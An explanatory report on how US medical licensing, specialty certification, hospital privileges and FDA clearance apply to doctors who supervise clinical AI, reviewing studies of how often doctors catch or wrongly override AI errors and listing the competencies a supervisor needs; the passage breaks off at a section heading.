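# Licensing doctors to supervise AI: what they must understand, how to test it, and how to organise oversight

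## What a medical licence certifies and where AI enters the doctor's decisions

A medical licence is legal permission to practise medicine. In the United States, each state grants its own through a medical board, while many other countries have a single national licensing body. Licensing exists to keep people without the necessary training or character from treating patients, and it lets patients assume that a licensed doctor has been checked for both.

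Doctors now make many of their decisions with help from artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that analyses scans, monitors vital signs, suggests diagnoses or drafts orders. An American Medical Association (AMA) survey published in June 2026 found that 81% of US physicians use AI, more than double the 2023 share. A lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), speaking in a personal capacity, cited the survey in the talk *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. An *output* is anything such a system gives the doctor about a patient, such as a score, alert, marked image, diagnosis, recommendation or draft order. The *supervising doctor* is the licensed physician responsible for what happens next.

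### Four gates

Before an AI output affects a patient in an American hospital, the doctor has normally passed three checks, and the software may have passed a fourth. Different bodies control these checks.

Every US state has a medical practice act that sets the requirements for practising medicine and gives a board authority to enforce them. According to FSMB's *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, boards consist mostly of volunteer physicians and members of the public, usually appointed by the governor. They issue licences, investigate complaints, discipline doctors and adopt policies on how doctors should practise. FSMB's *About Physician Licensure* explains that applicants must have a medical degree, have completed at least one year of supervised training after it, have passed a national licensing examination (usually the United States Medical Licensing Examination) and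 be physically, mentally and morally fit to practise safely. Doctors renew their licences every year or two, and nearly all states then require evidence of continuing medical education. These requirements don't vary by specialty. The licence covers "the general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", so a radiologist who looks at AI-marked scans all day may hold the same licence as a psychiatrist in the same state who never sees one.

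Specialty certificates do depend on a doctor's field. Private boards issue them, and 24 of those boards belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). Each of the 24 sets the standards and runs the examinations for its specialty, and more than one million US physicians hold a certificate from one of them, according to ABMS's *Discover Your Future as a Board Certified Physician*. ABMS (2025) describes certification as a voluntary addition to the licence, which is the legal minimum. Most doctors still get certified, partly because hospitals look for it. Boards can also impose requirements after the first examination. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) requires 100 points of approved activities every five years and a knowledge assessment at least every ten, according to its *Board Certification Basics*. A specialty board could therefore add AI to its examination without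 waiting for a legislature, but a doctor who failed could still practise because they would still have a licence.

A hospital privilege is a hospital's permission for a named doctor to perform a named procedure, or use a named tool, on its premises. Federal rules leave the decision to the hospital's governing body, which first hears from the existing medical staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the criteria must be individual character, competence, training, experience and judgment, and a specialty certificate cannot be the only ground. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency behind those rules, recommends that hospitals appraise each practitioner at least every 24 months. Under its guidelines, a hospital can then continue, revise or end the privileges. This is the most specific check on the doctor, since a hospital can ask about the AI system it has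 bought, but it does not cover a doctor who uses an AI tool in a private office.

The fourth gate concerns the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold, and it names three routes for devices that use AI. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 AI devices then on the agency's list had come through 510(k) clearance. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

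The FDA describes its review of AI devices as a focused check of safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough for the device's *intended use*, in a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Intended use means the patients, setting and purpose for which the maker validated the system. The Federation lawyer warned regulators that the use the FDA has cleared is usually narrower than the sales material suggests. If a doctor uses the device for a patient outside the cleared use, the FDA's review does not cover that patient. The FDA also does not assess the doctor who will read the output.

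Some clinical software never goes to the FDA for review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device, broadly those that let the doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation. Programs that analyse medical images still count as devices. For AI that is not a device, the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) found no national policy or governance structure to guide development or adoption. The doctor's judgement may be the only check on such a program unless the hospital adds its own.

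### The systems a doctor supervises

The Federation lawyer sorted medical AI by how far the human is from the decision. Administrative tools handle scheduling, letters and transcription. They involve no clinical judgement, but they still carry risks. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is responsible for its contents, and state boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on poor record-keeping, according to FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Four other kinds of system are closer to the patient and need stronger supervision from a doctor.

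An *image classifier* assigns a picture to a category. Developers train it on images labelled with the correct category, and it learns which patterns go with which label. In dermatology, the picture might be a photograph of a mole and the categories melanoma and harmless. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 editorial in the Journal of Medical Regulation, notes a concern that the training images may not include enough variety of patients or stages of disease. A patient unlike those in the training and test data is an *out-of-distribution patient*, for whom the stated accuracy may not hold. Classifiers and related systems make up much of the AI the FDA has authorised, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that authorisations are concentrated in specialties that use many images.

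A *monitoring system* follows a patient over time and raises an alert when the readings suggest trouble. The danger may be that it fails to raise one. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, training material on legal risk, gives a hypothetical case about a tool called VitalSign. A patient, Mr Park, develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after an operation. His recent surgery and existing illnesses have given several of his vital signs unusual baselines, and the tool misses the sepsis. By the time the nurse notices and calls a physician, he is severely ill, and he dies. One question for the audience is what the hospital had told its nurses about VitalSign's performance. The case also shows that the supervising doctor may not be the first person to see an alert or notice that one is missing.

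A *language model* learns from huge amounts of text and generates new text. A doctor might describe a patient with fatigue, weight loss, low blood pressure and darkening skin, and get back a list of possible diagnoses with failure of the adrenal glands at the top. Unlike a mole classifier, which can only choose among its categories, a language model can propose anything, and its explanation reads just as fluently when the diagnosis is wrong. The Medical Futurist reports that no device on the FDA's list used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. If that is right, a doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis is using a tool the FDA has not authorised for that purpose.

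An *agent* takes actions. UpDoc, for example, adjusts insulin doses, orders laboratory tests and checks in with patients between visits, within limits that a clinician sets. The Federation lawyer described it as the first AI agent to get FDA clearance, in December 2025. It is unclear how this fits with The Medical Futurist's count; perhaps the part that the FDA cleared does not depend on a language model. A doctor can check the output of the other three kinds before acting on it, but much of the supervision of an agent may consist of setting the limits beforehand and reading the record afterwards. Some services now act with no doctor checking each case.

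### Measuring the machine and measuring the doctor

Makers usually report a classifier's accuracy as two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag.

Suppose a mole classifier examines 1,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. It flags 90 of the melanomas, so its sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%. It leaves 810 of the 900 harmless moles unflagged, so its specificity is 810/900, also 90%. It misses 10 cancers and raises 90 false alarms, making 100 mistakes in all.

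Both numbers describe the machine working alone. A patient gets the decision that comes out after a doctor has looked, and the doctor can repair the machine's mistakes or add new ones. Say that a dermatologist reviews all 1,000 outputs, with these invented results:

| | Doctor follows the output | Doctor overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (900)** | 864 correct decisions | 36 wrongful overrides |
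| **AI wrong (100)** | 40 errors get through | 60 errors caught |

The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the supervising doctor notices and corrects, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Overriding a wrong output counts as a catch only if the doctor's own decision is right, and the figures in the table are based on the assumption that it always is. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the doctor replaces with a wrong decision, here 36 out of 900, or 4%.

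Both rates are needed to judge a supervisor, because a doctor who rejected every output would let none of the AI's errors through but would be useless. In the example, the doctor's review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 76 (40 plus 36). A better classifier, 95% sensitive and 95% specific, would make 50 mistakes in 1,000. If the doctor's two rates stayed the same, the doctor would let 20 of those errors through and change 38 of the 950 correct outputs to wrong ones. That would make 58 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if the classifier had worked alone.

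Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the wrongful override rate. As the AI improves, *e* shrinks, and a doctor has to override more selectively to be of any use. The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who prevents a few missed melanomas but causes many unnecessary biopsies may still benefit patients.

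*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The 40 errors that got through include any caused by automation bias, but some of those moles may have been so hard to read that a careful dermatologist without AI would also have got them wrong. To separate the two causes, a tester has to know how doctors do on the same cases without AI. The distinction matters to anyone writing a requirement, because more training in dermatology will not correct a doctor's failure to check the AI's answers.

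### Who answers for a wrong output

In the United States, medical boards by default regulate the doctor, not the tool, and the doctor is responsible for the tool's use. FSMB's 2024 policy, which is guidance to state boards rather than law, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and liable to be held accountable for any harm. It recommends more scrutiny the closer a tool's function comes to practising medicine. Doctors should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation, even if the patient does well, and should record their reason for departing from one. Even when an algorithm is too complex for anyone to trace, the policy expects a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. The policy that the AMA announced in November 2026, in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, rules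 out transferring responsibility to the software by making it a licensee.

In May 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, objected that the Federation's principles created a new duty and made the physician solely liable, Law360 reported. Ehrenfeld thought responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. That may well be the doctor when a mole classifier's answer plainly does not fit the mole, but it is much less obviously the doctor when a monitoring tool gives no alert for a patient whose readings its developers never allowed for. Who should be responsible therefore depends a good deal on how many of these errors a competent doctor can catch.

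The licence offers little help with that, because boards have not yet said what competence a doctor needs to supervise AI. The 2024 policy expects doctors to understand the tools they use and urges them to take accredited courses, but sets no test. Legislators have also relied on the licence. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed, qualified physician or other clinical professional to supervise AI that helps decide whether care is medically necessary, which determines insurance cover. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* reports that the supervisor must have reviewed the patient's records, but its summary mentions no requirement to know anything about the AI.

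The Federation lawyer reported that a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023, though most had got no further than awareness. In May 2026 the Federation set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) lists "practitioner qualifications and oversight responsibilities" among the matters the workgroup still has to work out. The workgroup's report is due before the House of Delegates in April 2027. For now, a board can discipline a doctor for trusting a bad output even if it has never specified or tested the skill the doctor lacked.

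## How well doctors catch AI errors now

Researchers often test whether doctors catch an AI's errors by planting the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six short written case descriptions. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

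Doctors with the unchanged advice averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning. Those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Only half of the second group's cases came with flawed advice, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average loss.

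Part of this gap comes from the absence of good advice, since a doctor who ignored the bad advice completely would still tend to score below a colleague whose AI had supplied the right answer. The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of AI training are still vulnerable to bad AI advice, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

### Accepting wrong outputs

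Asking doctors for their own answer first makes it easier to see what the AI changed. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, and after each one saw the answer from an AI system called CORA. CORA searches medical guidelines and a textbook, passes what it finds to the language model Llama-4 Scout, and shows the sources behind its answer. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

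On 48 occasions the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer 31 times (64.6%) and gave it up 17 times. The published counts also allow a calculation of the catch rate and wrongful override rate over all 736 decisions:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right (644)** | 577 | 67 |
| **CORA wrong (92)** | 31 | 61 |

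The catch rate was 34% (31 of 92) and the wrongful override rate was 10% (67 of 644). The catch rate is much lower than 64.6% because it also counts 44 wrong outputs on questions that the doctors had got wrong by themselves, and they corrected none of these. Of the 61 errors that doctors did not correct, only 17 involved a doctor abandoning a right answer. Teaching doctors to be more suspicious of AI might have achieved little in the other 44 cases, because they had not found the right answer by themselves.

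A Spanish experiment suggests the same. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant based on GPT-4o produced suggestions throughout, but the doctors saw them in only some consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. This suggests doctors would often have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, but with only 13 doctors the study could easily have missed a real effect.

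The cases in that experiment were deliberately hard, and doctors can do poorly on hard cases even without AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised experiment that analysed decisions by 228 doctors, those working without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. A licensing board cannot reasonably expect doctors to correct an AI on cases that most of their competent colleagues get wrong.

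Omissions, such as a missing test or referral, can also be harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis, because an incomplete answer can look complete. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Depending on the system, the answers contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these severe errors were omissions. Planting a wrong diagnosis in an AI's answer tests whether a doctor can reject a bad suggestion, but not whether the doctor would notice a missing one.

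#### Does experience help?

Experience helps doctors somewhat in catching AI errors. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so these figures do not depend on any particular AI model.

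These results may still be a poor guide to practice. Real systems can be wrong much less than 30% of the time, and doctors may respond differently to them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, pathologists accepted the AI's error in place of a correct diagnosis. It is unclear why this is so much better than the mammography result. The tasks differed, and the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study may have made the radiologists unusually trusting.

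*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025. Two of them found that experts followed incorrect advice less often than non-experts. Seniority therefore seems to offer some protection, but not enough for a board to exempt senior doctors from a requirement. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

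#### Does AI training help?

There is little evidence so far that training or knowledge of AI helps doctors catch its errors. The doctors in Pakistan did poorly after a 20-hour course, but there was no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may still have helped. Jackson and colleagues found only a few studies on doctors' knowledge of AI. One found no effect on the quality of decisions, and another found that doctors who knew more did worse. This evidence is thin and concerns general familiarity and general courses. We can learn almost nothing from it about practising on an AI's actual mistakes with immediate feedback, which is how doctors learn many other skills.

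#### Do explanations help?

Of 13 studies in the same review that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. This agrees with an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). According to *AI Consilium* (2026), that study found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

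Doctors' accuracy depends a good deal on how the AI's diagnosis is presented. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while neither of the other formats produced a significant gain.

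The paper suggests that the reasoning lets radiologists spot the model's errors, but its figures support this only when reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Those with step-by-step reasoning followed it in 30% of cases, about the same as those who saw only a diagnosis (25% to 31%). Part of the advantage of reasoning over no explanation must therefore have had another source. GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason (80% of cases against 75%), and the radiologists were at least as willing to follow its right answers.

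Citations had an even more lopsided effect in the dermatology study. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time (23 of 25) when they thought no source supported CORA's, but only 35% of the time (8 of 23) when they thought at least one did. A source can be about the right disease without establishing the answer. The numbers of cases are small, and the doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been persuaded first and found the source convincing afterwards.

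#### Do warnings help?

General warnings that a system is unreliable appear to do little to stop doctors from following its incorrect advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Warning doctors about the specific case is more promising. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Qazi group gave 72 doctors trained in AI six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored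 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the clearest evidence that the problem can be reduced, but the improvement came from an addition to the software, and the doctors had learned nothing new. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light is a second opinion from more AI, so it will stay green if all the models make the same mistake.

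### Rejecting right outputs

A doctor who ignores good advice from an AI may also harm the patient. This mistake attracts less attention, perhaps because the patient receives the care they would have had without the AI and nobody notices the mistake.

Doctors in the dermatology study often did not adopt CORA's correct answers. On 171 occasions the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of them (36%) the doctor did not adopt the correction. Doctors took the right answer 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% when they did not. Citations thus made right answers more persuasive, as well as wrong ones. Because CORA was right far more often than wrong, the doctors' accuracy rose overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%.

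Doctors also leave out good suggestions that they have asked AI for. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified US generalists to write treatment plans for six patients each. The doctors used conventional references for two patients, could chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved the plans, but the chat records showed that doctors often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. Doctors sent an average of only 1.8 messages per conversation. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those chats. However, the specialists who wrote the scoring rules considered only medical harm, and a doctor in practice might have good reason to leave out an extra blood test because of cost or inconvenience.

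It is less clear what reduces this failure. Of the ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that looked at how doctors used AI advice, five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Experience may therefore lead doctors to reject more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its right advice. Distrust of AI matters too. In two studies, doctors with negative attitudes to AI accepted the same kind of advice more readily when they thought a human had given it. In one study, an educational intervention did not change trust in AI. None of the trials described here compared how often trained and untrained doctors reject right outputs.

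Letting doctors see how the AI reached its answer may help more. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one of which could use tools that left a trail doctors could check. Doctors distrusted 37 correct answers from the version without tools and only 5 from the version with them. They trusted 67 wrong answers from the version without tools and 49 from the version with them. These counts partly reflect how often each version was right, but they suggest that a checkable trail does more to help doctors accept right answers than to help them reject wrong ones. In the radiology trial, too, doctors accepted 91% to 94% of right diagnoses when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% when it gave only a diagnosis.

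A false warning about a correct AI output could lead the doctor to reject it. The traffic-light trial does not show whether this happened, because its overall score combined cases with and without AI errors.

### Weighing the output badly against one's own evidence

A doctor often has to combine the AI's output with their own assessment rather than simply accept or reject it. If a radiologist thinks pneumonia is unlikely and the AI puts the probability at 70%, the right estimate may lie in between. To find it, the radiologist must judge how much the AI's output adds to what they already know.

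*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading of the image.

A radiologist who counts the same evidence twice will be far too sure of a diagnosis. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a patient has a one in ten chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by 4, and the AI's output, taken by itself, would also multiply them by 4. If the two were independent, the odds would become 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 64%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds no information, and the odds are only 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a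 probability of 31%. In a case like this, double counting raises the radiologist's estimate too far, while giving the AI too little weight lowers it. A course that simply urged doctors to trust AI more could therefore correct the second mistake and make the first worse.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote that paper, about his team's study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them on a common measure of how well predictions separate sick from healthy patients. AI advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, but did harm when the AI was uncertain. Showing doctors how certain the AI is might therefore help. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that this improved diagnosis, although performance fell when the AI expressed high certainty.

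Pathologists in another experiment leaned on the AI more. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Researchers often describe the influence of advice with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

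If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5, because the pathologist moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. Using a related statistical model, the researchers found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own. AI improved performance overall, but the experts dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%.

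Time pressure increased the AI's influence. It did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been surer of their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, which is worrying because a doctor's confidence may rise along with dependence on the tool. Whether relying less on the AI improved the estimates depends on whether the pathologist or the AI was closer to the truth.

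Doctors can also interpret an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding what to do next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images, examined separately the category trainees assigned to each image and the follow-up they recommended. When the AI estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the right category, 19.4% of follow-up decisions still changed to match the AI. An examination that tested only image interpretation would have missed this.

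There is little evidence on how to help doctors weigh AI advice better. Experience made the pathologists less likely to be swayed by the AI, but Agarwal's team found errors among professional radiologists too. None of these three experiments tested whether a course could teach doctors to ask if the AI was relying on the same evidence as they were. Contextual information, meaning facts about the patient that the AI did not have, did help the radiologists.

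### When the AI is the better judge

Sceptics of human oversight can point to a growing number of studies in which AI alone did better than doctors using it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this. Fifty doctors worked through up to six vignettes, some with GPT-4 and some without. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

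The pattern has mostly held since. The generalists with GPT-5.4 scored below leading language models working alone, and GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists in the trial of explanations. In the dermatology study, the counts in the table above imply that 87.5% of CORA's answers were right before doctors reviewed them and 82.6% were right afterwards. The doctors corrected 31 errors and introduced 67, which is well short of the break-even point for oversight. CORA did, however, help doctors a lot when they began with the wrong answer.

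The wider literature is slightly more favourable to collaboration between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments, not all of them medical. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate gain, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23, a small shortfall. The shortfall was larger for tasks that involved making decisions, which make up most of a supervising doctor's work.

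Some researchers conclude that doctors should stop reviewing certain outputs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions properly, each case should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist working with AI. In a 2025 editorial, Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol also called for a clear separation of roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

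The gap between the AI and the assisted doctor can be smaller, though. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same vignettes as Goh's team but gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. The doctors scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. But when the doctor went first, consulting the AI lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

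#### How far the models have moved on

Every language model in these trials is now out of date. Goh's, Everett's and Spitzer's teams used GPT-4, while the first Pakistani trial and the Spanish trial used GPT-4o. The dermatology study used Llama-4 Scout, which was weaker than GPT-5 in the researchers' own tests. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in a comparison by Wu's team in April 2026, but newer models have since replaced it.

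This matters most for comparisons between doctors and AI. Better models make fewer errors, so these comparisons will probably shift further in the AI's favour, at least on tasks like these. Results about what doctors do when an output is wrong should last longer because they depend more on the doctor, and the mammography study used no AI at all. But these results will change too. Wu and colleagues warn that as systems become more capable, their harmful errors become harder to detect. If so, doctors may catch a smaller share of future errors than they caught in studies that used GPT-4o's mistakes or mistakes invented by a researcher.

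#### What the vignettes leave out

The main reply to the sceptics is that these experiments remove the doctor's best reason for disagreeing with the AI, which is information the AI doesn't have. The doctor and the AI receive the same text in a vignette, but a doctor in a clinic can also see that the patient is grey and sweating, or hear from a daughter that the patient hasn't been taking the tablets. A doctor who knew Mr Park's unusual baseline would have had grounds to doubt a monitoring tool that raised no alert, however good the tool was on average.

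Someone also has to write up the patient as a vignette, which is a large part of the diagnostic work. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which GPT-5 diagnosed 76% of chest cases correctly from radiologists' written summaries of the images. GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, got 27% right. The models differ, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the summaries, but calling a system "AI alone" overstates its independence when it starts from a radiologist's findings.

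The best support for this reply comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that patient information improved radiologists' performance, whereas AI predictions did not. But the same radiologists were poor at combining the two sources, and knowing something the AI does not helps only if the doctor can tell when it should change the decision.

The Spanish study partly answers the objection. Its doctors had to question a patient, who volunteered nothing, and choose which examinations to request. AI assistance still raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the patients were simulated, the doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, and at least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker. The assistant also listened to the whole conversation. With tools like this, the only information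 the doctor has that the AI lacks is what nobody says aloud, such as how the patient looks or how an abdomen feels, though the doctor also chooses what to ask.

No one knows how often that remaining advantage keeps an AI's error from harming a patient. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings.

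## What a supervising doctor should be required to understand

Requiring doctors to understand AI is only useful if it changes what they do when an output is wrong. Each item in a standard should therefore describe something a doctor can do, so that an examiner or hospital can check it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 sources on the legal and ethical problems of AI in women's health and lists the abilities that make a clinician competent to use it. Eight of the nine items below come from that list. The other, knowing a tool's documented failures, comes from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Santangelo's list also includes protecting patients' data, which is important but omitted here because it does not help a doctor judge an output.

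### Nine things a competent supervisor can do

Two invented tools will serve as examples. One marks suspected fractures on wrist X-rays. The other monitors the cardiotocograph (CTG), a continuous trace of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour, and alerts staff when the baby may be short of oxygen.

#### State the intended use

The doctor should be able to state the tool's intended use and notice when a task falls outside it. The fracture tool might be for adults in an emergency department, where it sorts the queue so that a radiologist sees the likely fractures first. An unmarked X-ray means only that the image can wait. A doctor who sends a patient home because the X-ray is unmarked is using the tool for a task nobody has validated it for. The CTG tool might be for single babies at full term, which rules out twins and a baby arriving at 30 weeks.

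#### Recognise an out-of-distribution patient

A patient can fall within a tool's intended use and still be unlike the people in its training and test data, and the tool's label may be vague about age. Children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage that look like gaps on an X-ray. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrists, flagging large numbers of healthy bones. The training data presumably included some children, so a doctor who asked only whether any were included could be falsely reassured.

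With the CTG tool, the doctor might notice that the mother has had an opioid, which can reduce the normal variation in the baby's heart rate, and ask whether the maker tested the tool on traces from mothers given opioids.

Doctors cannot detect some mismatches while treating a patient. Pneumonia detectors have relied on features peculiar to one hospital instead of signs of disease, and a radiologist could not tell this from a single X-ray. The hospital has to find these problems by testing the tool on its own patients. A fair standard would require doctors to spot only the differences they can see or look up, such as age, anatomy, treatment and equipment.

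#### Read the performance figures

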